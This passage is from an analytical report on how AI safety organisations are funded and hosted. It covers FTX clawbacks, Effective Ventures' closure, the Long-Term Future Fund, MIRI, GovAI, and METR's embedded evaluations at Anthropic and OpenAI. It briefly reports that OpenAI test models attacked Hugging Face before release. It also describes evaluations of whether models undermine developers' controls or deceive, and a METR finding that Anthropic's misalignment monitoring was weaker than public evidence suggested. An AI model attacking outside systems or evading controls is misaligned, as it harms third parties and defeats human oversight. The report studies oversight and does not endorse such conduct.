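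Effective Ventures says that all the money it paid in the settlement came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. This mattered to its projects because few people will give to a charity if they suspect that their gift will go to another organization's creditors, and Effective Ventures could not rule that out for the thirteen months before it settled.

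BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also chose to return all its FTX money under a settlement. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, said some grantees were missing money they had been promised, while others were trying to repay their grants before being ordered to.

There was a moral as well as a legal argument for grantees to return the money. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars from FTX's customers, who had never agreed to pay for research. But a researcher who had spent a grant on a year's rent and salary had done nothing wrong and might have nothing left to return. The estate had little reason to pursue such people, since a lawsuit over a small grant could cost more than it recovered. Of the fund's first 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and those 119 totaled about $2 million.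 Still, recipients could not be sure the estate would leave them alone, and someone who might owe $40,000 may well keep the money in the bank instead of spending it on research.

### Effective Ventures after the settlement

Effective Ventures survived the clawback but then decided to close. It had begun in 2011 as an umbrella for two small projects and had become a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lets projects with no legal existence of their own use its charitable status, payroll and bank account. This makes new projects much easier to start. By November 2022 it housed three independent researchers and eleven projects, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the careers service 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund.

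The disadvantage was that the projects shared their risks. Each had its own budget and leader, but they legally belonged to the same one or two charities, so a claim over one project's grant could threaten the charity that employed the other projects' staff. Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the organisation had no policy for what would happen if one project endangered the rest. Before FTX collapsed, neither charity had a chief executive, and the British one had hired its only in-house lawyer in July 2022.

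Effective Ventures was also too close to FTX. One of the British charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests, but it found that people could not always tell which organisation the two trustees were acting for. The charity did not require new trustees to declare conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently once the crisis began. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known of the fraud.

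Much of this weakness came from growing too fast. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* gives the British charity's income and staff for five years.

| Year to 30 June | Income | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £18.7m | 29 |
| 2022 | £140.6m | 49 |
| 2023 | £62.0m | 102 |
| 2024 | £31.7m | 109 |
| 2025 | £12.1m | 68 |

Some of the fall may be an accounting effect, because the British charity controlled the American one until December 2022 and its earlier figures may include both. The last drop is also partly due to several projects leaving. Even so, the organisation's income rose more than sevenfold in a year while its staff grew by two-thirds, so it was bound to have trouble supervising the money.

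In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn every project into a separate legal body and take on no new ones. They expected this to take one or two years, but it has taken longer. The Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) dates the departure of four projects. The Centre for the Governance of AI left first, on 15 November 2024, three years after it had left Oxford. Forethought, the research group that Ord and Moorhouse joined, followed in February 2025, then 80,000 Hours in March and Non-Trivial, which runs courses for teenagers, in April.

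Leaving a host takes work and money. 80,000 Hours (2025) had to set up two new bodies with separate boards, a nonprofit company to run its services and a charity to take donations. Another project, the Centre for Effective Altruism, runs conferences and supports local groups. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to help it leave, and a second grant to the American charity for the same purpose. The Centre planned to leave with EA Funds as one organisation in July 2025, according to its post *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

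Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) noted that the British charity has postponed its closure from "2025 or beyond" to "2026 or beyond". It was still filing accounts that February. Robinson doesn't think fiscal sponsorship is a bad idea in itself, and reports that some project leaders still thought joining had been the right choice. Sponsorship let a dozen small groups start work years earlier than they might have alone. The outcome for them was also better than the one at Oxford, because most of the projects are continuing even though their host is closing.

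Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, in April 2022 with £17 million from Open Philanthropy and used it for workshops, many of them on catastrophic risks. FTX did not fund the purchase, but Open Philanthropy later explained that FTX's promises had made money seem plentiful and had lowered its own standard for grants. Partly because FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy changed its mind and asked Effective Ventures to sell the house, as their agreement allowed. The charity closed the venue in 2024, wrote £8.6 million off its value and sold it in November 2025 for £5.95 million.

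### Good Ventures narrows its giving

After FTX collapsed, much of the field relied even more heavily on Good Ventures. The foundation gives mainly through Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy's staff look for projects and recommend grants, and Good Ventures provides the money. A grantee therefore has to satisfy both organizations, but usually meets only Open Philanthropy's staff.

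In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which together received less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new areas in the near future. It still expected its total giving to rise. Open Philanthropy had already told the affected grantees, and it publicly apologised for the unpleasant surprise. It didn't publish a list of what Good Ventures was dropping, so other donors who might have stepped in had to compile one from what grantees said. Their list included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Some of the other cuts also concerned AI.

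A small cut for a donor can be a large loss for the organisations it funds. Suppose a donor that gives away $500 million a year stops funding a field that receives $5 million of it. The donor has cut only 1 per cent of its giving, but if the field's organisations get 80 per cent of their income from this donor, their combined budget falls from $6.25 million to $1.25 million. The British Effective Ventures charity is in a similar position. Open Philanthropy provided £7.1 million of its £12.1 million income, or 59 per cent, in the year to June 2025. The charity's accounts list this dependence among its main risks, and the only protection they describe is an expectation that Open Philanthropy would give "ample warning".

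Losing a large donor can also make other funding harder to find. Smaller donors often stay away while the large one is there, because they reasonably assume that a good project will find money without them. When the large donor leaves, no other donor has the staff or experience to judge that kind of work. Some may also assume the work was poor, even if the large donor left for other reasons.

Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with. In the public discussion that followed, Moskovitz said that every area he funded took some of his attention, and that areas he had doubts about were harder to defend. He was willing to accept such burdens for causes he was sure of, and mentioned his anxiety about retaliation for his political work that year. But after long thought, he was still not convinced that he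 should help insects as well as chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about such work lead it.

Many of the replies were sceptical. One reader could not see why research on digital minds should take more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't value the work. That suspicion seems partly right, and Moskovitz didn't really deny it. But belief and attention are hard to separate, because a donor who is convinced of a project's value will put up with criticism they would otherwise find exhausting.

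Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, said Open Philanthropy bore much of the responsibility for the concentration of funding it now regretted. He had spent years on systems to bring more donors into the field, including a programme called Lightspeed Grants, and said Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for them and had discouraged him from working on them. Another commenter objected that these systems already had a wealthy backer in Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and that a scheme run on Open Philanthropy's money would not have been very independent of it. Habryka answered that he had wanted help only with development and running costs, in order to attract new donors later.

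Moskovitz told Habryka he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded him, and that he too wanted more donors. He had thought FTX was the start of this, and became preoccupied with the problem again when FTX failed. He expected the cuts to push people to look for other money, which he thought would be good for these causes in the long run. He could be right, but the organisations that would have to find those donors had just lost the money to pay a fundraiser.

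Habryka also warned of a chilling effect, in which people who hope for a grant avoid work or opinions the donor might dislike. Moskovitz accepted, from Habryka's description, that his decisions had had this effect, but said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. A donor can therefore influence what people publish without employing them or having any right to edit their work. This influence is very hard to measure because it keeps papers from being written at all.

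On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was again willing to consider grants on digital minds and on a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. It would also consider a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term direction, case by case. Open Philanthropy called this a fairly minor change, because it was by then working with other donors who could pay for such work anyway. But the change may have come too late for a field that had lost its main funder in 2024. After more than a year, an organisation with six months of savings would have closed, and its staff would have found other jobs. Open Philanthropy also did not promise anyone money, and was still deciding where work on digital minds would fit and whether to invite applications.

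### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund, which was unrelated to the FTX Future Fund, began in 2017 and pooled gifts from donors who wanted somebody else to choose the recipients. In recent years it mostly supported AI safety, often through small grants to individuals who were learning the subject or starting a project. Anyone could apply at any time without knowing the managers. Most of the managers did this work part-time while doing research or running their own organisations.

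The managers closed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026, although it still had money and no donor had withdrawn. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the managers, gives several reasons. Other funders now supported much of the same work, and the managers had more valuable things to do. The writer also doubted that full-time grantmakers could replace them, because people who only read applications lose touch with the work they are judging.

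Another reason was the fund's host. After the 2025 merger, the Long-Term Future Fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which would be legally responsible if a grant went wrong. Some of the grants the writer was keenest on were awkward for a charity to make, such as payments to individuals or companies, or funding for work close to political advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and the writer noticed that grants the centre could not easily handle were starting to seem not worth considering. The centre had not forbidden anything, and the writer thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way.

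The managers chose not to hand the fund's name to a new team because they thought its reputation came from the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own. This was unusually honest, since most institutions keep their name when the people change. The managers were also in effect admitting that the fund depended on a small group, much as other institutions depend on a single founder. Donors had trusted the managers more than the fund, so when the managers left, there was little to pass on except the money.

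About $3.7 million remained. The managers gave $0.9 million of it to the new Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin and under the same host. Like the Long-Term Future Fund, it makes small, early grants and accepts applications at any time. Without this gift, it would have had to raise money before it could promise any grants. The other $2.8 million was for projects that had already applied and for similar long-term work, most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform Habryka had started.

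Lightcone Commons uses a method called the S-Process, which earlier programmes had used to distribute over $100 million. Evaluators rank the projects by priority. Each funder then decides which evaluators to trust and how much weight to give each. If several funders want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they would contribute $200,000 and $100,000 to a $300,000 project. A funder who dislikes one evaluator's taste can follow another's, so the method spreads the judgement as well as the money among several people.

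Habryka's platform planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with new rounds about every three months. Its funders included Moskovitz and Tallinn. Two years earlier, Habryka had been one of Moskovitz's most persistent critics. Both men had said in 2024 that they wanted a platform like this.

Most applicants probably lost little, since the managers had already passed on almost all the applications they had permission to share. One reader raised a remaining concern about conflicts of interest. Habryka, a manager of the old fund, runs the platform that received much of its balance. The platform waived its fees on that money to avoid any appearance of a conflict, but in such a small field many grantees will still be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them. The same was true of the old fund, and perhaps of any fund whose managers know the subject.

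### What protects a grantee

The three cases left grantees in very different positions.

| | FTX Future Fund | Good Ventures | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the money stopped | The donor went bankrupt | The donor lost interest in some areas | The managers wanted to do other things |
| Warning | A few days at most | Private notice before the public announcement | Time to move applications elsewhere |
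| Grants already promised | Many unpaid | No known defaults | Managers kept the balance for applicants and a successor |
| Money already received | The estate could demand it back | Safe | Safe |
| Replacement | None arranged | Other donors, and a partial return in 2025 | Two successors with money from the start |

Charities are usually advised to save, and savings would have helped a great deal in the Good Ventures case. A group with enough saved for a year could have looked for new donors or waited to see whether Good Ventures would reverse its decision. Savings were less useful in the FTX case. A grantee that had set its FTX grant aside avoided a debt it couldn't pay, but it still had to return the money, and could have kept its staff employed only with savings from other donors.

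Donors often make it hard for charities to save, because most grants pay for a named project and can't be spent on anything else. In June 2025 the British Effective Ventures charity had funds of £17.8 million, but £11.7 million belonged to particular projects and the house accounted for most of the rest, so the trustees had only £62,563 to use freely. A year earlier that figure was negative. A donor who wants its grantees to survive after it leaves would help them more with a modest unrestricted gift than with a larger one for a specific purpose.

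A second donor protects an institution if the first changes its mind, provided the two decide independently. It also protects against a donor's financial collapse if the two fortunes are separate, as those from FTX and Facebook were. But a second donor does little to help when a fund's managers leave. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled money from many people and still closed, because those donors had all delegated their judgement to the same managers. The managers left in an orderly way, with time to arrange successors. Had they fallen out or burned out, applicants might have waited months for a reply.

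A charity can also ask for notice. A written promise of a final grant, covering perhaps a year of costs, would cost a large donor very little and give the charity time to adjust. Open Philanthropy gave private notice in 2024, and its practice of warning grantees is why Effective Ventures felt able to rely on it. But such a practice depends on the funder's staff continuing to follow it, and a bankrupt donor can't give notice.

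### How concentrated the money is

The field has no regular audited account of who funds it, so any estimate of its dependence on Good Ventures is rough. Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for its work on catastrophic risks, which includes AI. The best figures come from single organisations. Open Philanthropy provided 45 per cent of the British Effective Ventures charity's income in the year to June 2024 and 59 per cent the year after. Its share rose even though its giving halved, because the charity's other income fell further. Not all the charity's projects worked on AI, and those that had left may have had a different mix of donors. It is still reasonable to guess from these few cases that Good Ventures provided more than half of all charitable money for AI safety in those years.

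Good Ventures' share is much smaller if the total includes money from companies and governments. AISI alone gets about £60 million a year from the British state, five times what the British Effective Ventures charity received from all its donors in its last reported year. But a charity that loses a grant can't easily replace it from these sources, because AISI spends most of its budget on its own work, and taking money from an AI company is awkward for someone who wants to criticise AI companies. Good Ventures' share of charitable money is therefore the relevant figure for independent critics.

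Concentrated funding also gives a lot of weight to the opinions of a few people. In 2025 Open Philanthropy dissolved the team that was supposed to compare priorities across catastrophic risks, and most of its members moved to other parts of the organisation. The team's last head said it had never found a useful role because the specialists in each area knew more than it did. A second research team ended later that year when its members took other jobs. Open Philanthropy may make better grants without these teams. But if its AI specialists overlook a good idea, fewer of their colleagues are now likely to notice, and few other donors are large enough to fund it instead.

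Donors are also gaining some indirect influence over boards. One of the three current trustees of the British Effective Ventures charity works for Open Philanthropy, as did another who resigned in March 2024. The charity discloses this, and a trustee who understands the main donor can be very useful. But the charity had a similar arrangement in 2022, when it got into difficulty partly because two of its trustees also worked with a major funder.

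New donors have begun to reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures. If Lightcone Commons repeated its first round every three months, it would distribute between $60 million and $100 million a year, though some of that would still be Moskovitz's money. The top of that range equals what the FTX Future Fund first planned for 2022. *Closing the LTFF* also describes funders who are working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, many of whom have become rich from their shares. If that money arrives, it would end the dependence on Good Ventures within a few years.

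Donations from AI company employees could create another kind of dependence. Hundreds of employees might give separately, but the value of their gifts would depend on the share prices of two or three companies. The FTX Future Fund also had several donors whose wealth came from a single source. A fall in AI shares would reduce the value of all these gifts at once, and probably Good Ventures' giving too, since much of Moskovitz's fortune came from technology shares. AI shares might well fall just when the public had grown more worried about AI and wanted more safety research.

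The new donors would also be funding people whose job is partly to judge the donors' employers. Many of these donors care deeply about safety, and some may have joined an AI company for that reason. They could fund work that other donors find too technical or too odd. But a research group that planned to accuse Anthropic or OpenAI of recklessness would have to consider how its donors there would react, much as Habryka's colleagues had to consider Moskovitz. Writing in a personal capacity, the manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure was nevertheless optimistic about the new money, and expected the field to have more trouble noticing good, overlooked ideas than finding enough people to read applications.

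## Independent nonprofits: METR, GovAI and MIRI

A nonprofit with its own board and bank account isn't subject to a faculty's hiring freeze or a minister's reorganisation. It still needs donors, though, and it needs companies' permission to study their unreleased AI models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left its host institution, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never had one. METR, which tests AI models, has its own board but now has staff working inside Anthropic.

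### GovAI after Oxford

Allan Dafoe, an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI, it succeeded two earlier research groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. GovAI left Oxford in June 2021, about a year after the faculty froze the institute's hiring.

GovAI's immediate reason for leaving Oxford was that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, and the university said he could not hold both positions. This is compatible with Sandberg's explanation that the group left to escape the faculty's restrictions, since the rule on dual appointments was one of them. GovAI kept its mission and most of its research after the move, and expected its new legal form to give it more freedom to train newcomers to the field.

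GovAI is the closest thing the field has to a controlled comparison. Until 2021 it shared a faculty, a main donor and a reputation with the rest of the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2025 GovAI had about 40 staff, and the institute had closed. But governments and companies also wanted far more advice on AI policy after 2022, while demand for research on the distant future grew much less, if at all. GovAI also changed its director when it left, whereas the institute kept Bostrom. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that people from the same institute could recruit and raise money once Oxford no longer controlled their contracts.

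GovAI became a project of Effective Ventures in 2021 and remained one until November 2024, so it was not fully independent during that period. Its previous host had obstructed hiring. Effective Ventures ran its payroll, but the arrangement also exposed GovAI to some of the legal risk from FTX's collapse.

Leaving Oxford also did little to widen GovAI's funding. An online encyclopedia entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, records that by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, and over $170,000 from EA Funds. Oxford could no longer close GovAI, but Open Philanthropy probably could have, since it had provided about 80 per cent of this money.

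### MIRI's savings

MIRI began in 2000, five years before the Future of Humanity Institute opened. According to MIRI (2025), its main work until about 2022 was technical research on how to build AI smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It then turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build such systems, and it now has teams for communications and for technical work on governance.

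MIRI's leaders chose that change themselves after reassessing their strategy in 2021 and 2022, and they did not need approval from a dean or minister. It would count as repurposing if a host had imposed it. A university centre that gave up its main line of research after two decades would have had to justify its continued existence to its department.

MIRI could afford the change because it had savings. In 2015 Soares, then its executive director, ran a fundraiser that brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had raised in one drive until then. MIRI (2024) reports annual expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023. Because it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had a smaller research programme, it needed no formal fundraiser for six years.

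MIRI was running down its reserves in the meantime. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, citing a tax filing, puts its 2024 revenue at $1.53 million, while it had expected to spend $5.6 million that year. A charity without savings would have had to dismiss most of its staff. MIRI aims to hold at least two years' costs in reserve, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, but expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more. That would last 15 months at its likely 2026 budget of $8 million a year.

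MIRI's 2025 fundraiser sought $6 million, enough to restore its two-year reserve. About 350 donors gave just over $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The total would have extended MIRI's reserves to about 20 months. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors had given only $514,853 by Christmas Eve, then gave $582,427 on the last day of the year. One fund still supplied nearly half the total, so having 350 donors reduced MIRI's risk less than their number suggests. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but by June it had received major new donations.

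Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI controlled its own savings, so its leaders could spend them as they liked, including on work its original donors may not have had in mind.

MIRI has also changed its chief executive several times, most recently in 2023, when Soares handed the job to Malo Bourgon. This shows that MIRI can replace its managers, but it is only limited evidence against founder dependence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found MIRI, has been its best-known thinker throughout, and MIRI has not yet had to replace him. He and Soares wrote the 2025 book that presents MIRI's case to the public.

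### METR's separation and its dependence on access

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and it became a separate nonprofit that December, at the end of what it called an "incubation period". The center shared the team's aims and helped it leave, so the spin-out was not a sign of failure.

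METR measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves and reviews companies' claims about their models' risks. It can do some of this with models already on sale. But to find out whether a company's next model is dangerous, or whether the company's monitoring works, METR needs things that only the company can provide.

For years METR got little of the access it thought a proper evaluation needed, and its early work with companies took place under non-disclosure agreements. People at METR warned readers not to assume that it officially oversaw the leading companies and would speak up if something alarming happened. They thought the main obstacle was the companies' unwillingness to share, more than METR's size.

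Access improved gradually. In 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and let OpenAI review the report. Sato, answering readers' questions, said the passages removed were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. None of the cuts affected the conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which let METR examine its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes out as it works.

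Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR was getting access like an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, but they have less access and less freedom to publish.

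Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Because METR took no fee, Anthropic can't threaten to stop paying, but it can still withdraw access. METR has no host in the usual sense, but Anthropic has two of a host's powers over this project. It decides what the team can see and can remove material from what the team publishes.

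### Testing METR's independence

METR had criticised Anthropic before the new arrangement began. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

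Anthropic then planned corrections to its report. METR published a second review that took them into account, but recommended that people read the first, which assessed what Anthropic had originally written. This suggests that METR was not trying to please Anthropic.

A harsher review followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public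 version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review came out five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, but it was done under the old ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to its comments. So the review is good evidence that METR would write something unwelcome to Anthropic, and that Anthropic would let METR publish it even when it could refuse. It is weaker evidence about the new access, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

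METR's deeper look inside Anthropic had begun in August and led to two publications on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In the second publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

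This time Anthropic used its broad right to redact "any non-public information". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred and list which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

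It seems odd that Anthropic cut nothing when it had a veto but cut a lot when it had less power. The most likely explanation is that reviewers with more access learn more secrets. If so, deeper access will tend to make METR's conclusions better informed but harder for others to check.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to provide the missing material. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee therefore has to take METR's word, much as the public does.

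Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR.

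The reviews partly answer the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to look for a miscounted survey response. But in all three, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low. It gave its reasons, which may well be right, but nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Friendship could matter more in that situation than in an argument over evidence.

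The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its main protection against being dismissed is the embarrassment this would cause Anthropic. That may deter a company that has just made a public promise, but it might not in a crisis.

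### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. But one of them, Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

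| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
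| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction leaves a serious gap because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's test models did when they attacked Hugging Face.

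Transluce did win some useful protections. It can report what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also get the full, unredacted findings, so somebody other than the executives will read them, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees may still hesitate to raise safety concerns, given the dismissals of the previous month.

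In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR, but it has not.

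OpenAI could also end its relationship with an assessor by letting a short agreement lapse, much as Oxford's faculty let contracts expire. Transluce says both sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

A company can also buy an assessor that has shareholders. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI could hire staff from METR or Transluce, but it couldn't buy either organization, because nonprofits have no owners to sell them.

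### The nonprofits that closed

GovAI, MIRI and METR are well known partly because they lasted, so they make independence look safer than it is. McAleese's list includes only three inactive technical organisations, but it probably misses others. The best-documented failure is Effective Ventures, whose own trustees decided to close it and had time to arrange for most of its projects to continue elsewhere.

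Smaller groups have less time before their money runs out. When Forethought published its *2025 Fundraiser*, it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue at the same size until June 2027, or $3.9 million to grow. This is normal for a young nonprofit with good researchers and no disputes. If a few donors turn down such an appeal, the staff find other jobs, and the group may close without a public statement.

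## How the failures compare and which hosts have lasted

Small nonprofits that close without a statement leave almost no record, so a comparison of hosts has to rely on the better-known cases. The table covers 25 institutions and gives their years in brackets, counted up to early December 2026.

| Institution | Host | Lifespan | Lever used | Warning | Kind of failure | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
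| Future of Humanity Institute | University | 2005–2024 (19) | Hiring freeze, then expiring contracts | Four years from the freeze | Closure | People and research |
| Global Priorities Institute | University | 2018–2025 (7) | Not public | Not public | Closure | Papers and research agendas |
| CSER | University | 2012– (14) | None | – | None | – |
| CSET | University | 2019– (7) | None | – | None | – |
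| CHAI | University | 2016– (10) | None | – | None | – |
| Superalignment | Company (OpenAI) | 2023–2024 (0.8) | Refusal of computing power, then reassignment | Days | Absorption | Staff, at first |
| AGI Readiness | Company (OpenAI) | To 2024 (1) | Limits on publishing, then reassignment | None known | Absorption | Staff and some projects |
| Mission Alignment | Company (OpenAI) | 2024–2026 (1.4) | Reassignment | None known | Absorption | Staff |
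| Preparedness | Company (OpenAI) | 2023–2026 (2.7) | Reassignment | About three weeks | Absorption, which OpenAI denies | Staff and the framework |
| Ethical AI | Company (Google) | 2017–2021 (3.3) | Removal of both leaders; tighter review of papers | Weeks at most | Loss of independence | Most staff |
| Ethics and society | Company (Microsoft) | 2020–2023 (3) | Reassignment, then layoffs | Five months | Closure | Other groups working on AI risk |
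| Responsible AI | Company (Meta) | 2022–2023 (1.4) | Reassignment | None known | Absorption | Staff |
| DeepMind's safety team | Company (Google) | 2017– (9) | None | – | None | – |
| Anthropic's safety teams | Company | 2021– (5) | Rewriting of the safety policy | None known | None, but less hold over launches | The teams |
| US institute | Government | 2023– (3.1) | Renaming, removal of a director, pause in reports | Days | Repurposing and loss of independence | Testing and budget |
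| AISI | Government | 2023– (3.1) | Renaming and transfer | None known | Mild repurposing at most | Nearly everything |
| EU AI Office | Government | 2024– (2.5) | Delay of some rules | Eight months | None | Powers over general-purpose models |
| Institutes in Japan, Canada and South Korea | Government | 2024– (6.9 in total) | None | – | None | – |
| FTX Future Fund | Donor | 2022 (0.7) | Bankruptcy | Days | Closure | Very little |
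| Long-Term Future Fund | Charity | 2017–2026 (9) | The managers' own decision | Time to pass on applications | Closure | $3.7 million and two successors |
| MIRI | None | 2000– (26) | None | – | None | – |
| GovAI after Oxford | None since 2024 | 2021– (5.5) | None | – | None | – |
| METR | None | 2023– (3) | Redactions by Anthropic | – | None | – |

Some of the lifespans are rough. AGI Readiness has no clear starting date, so it is listed at one year. The years for the Microsoft and Meta teams are counted from the earliest date when each certainly existed, so both figures may be too low. Google's Ethical AI team carried on after 2021, but the table counts only the years until it lost its leaders. GovAI's years at Oxford are included in the Future of Humanity Institute's 19. The table omits Good Ventures and Effective Ventures because they supported safety institutions but were not safety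 institutions themselves, and Meta's Responsible Innovation team because too little is known about when it began.

### Why hosts fail their institutions in different ways

Most of these hosts used the easiest method available to them. Oxford finds it almost impossible to dismiss an academic, but it can let a short contract expire without giving a reason. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, and the members of a dismissed safety team might join a rival. Moving the researchers to another team keeps them at the company and avoids a dispute. A donor can only withhold money.

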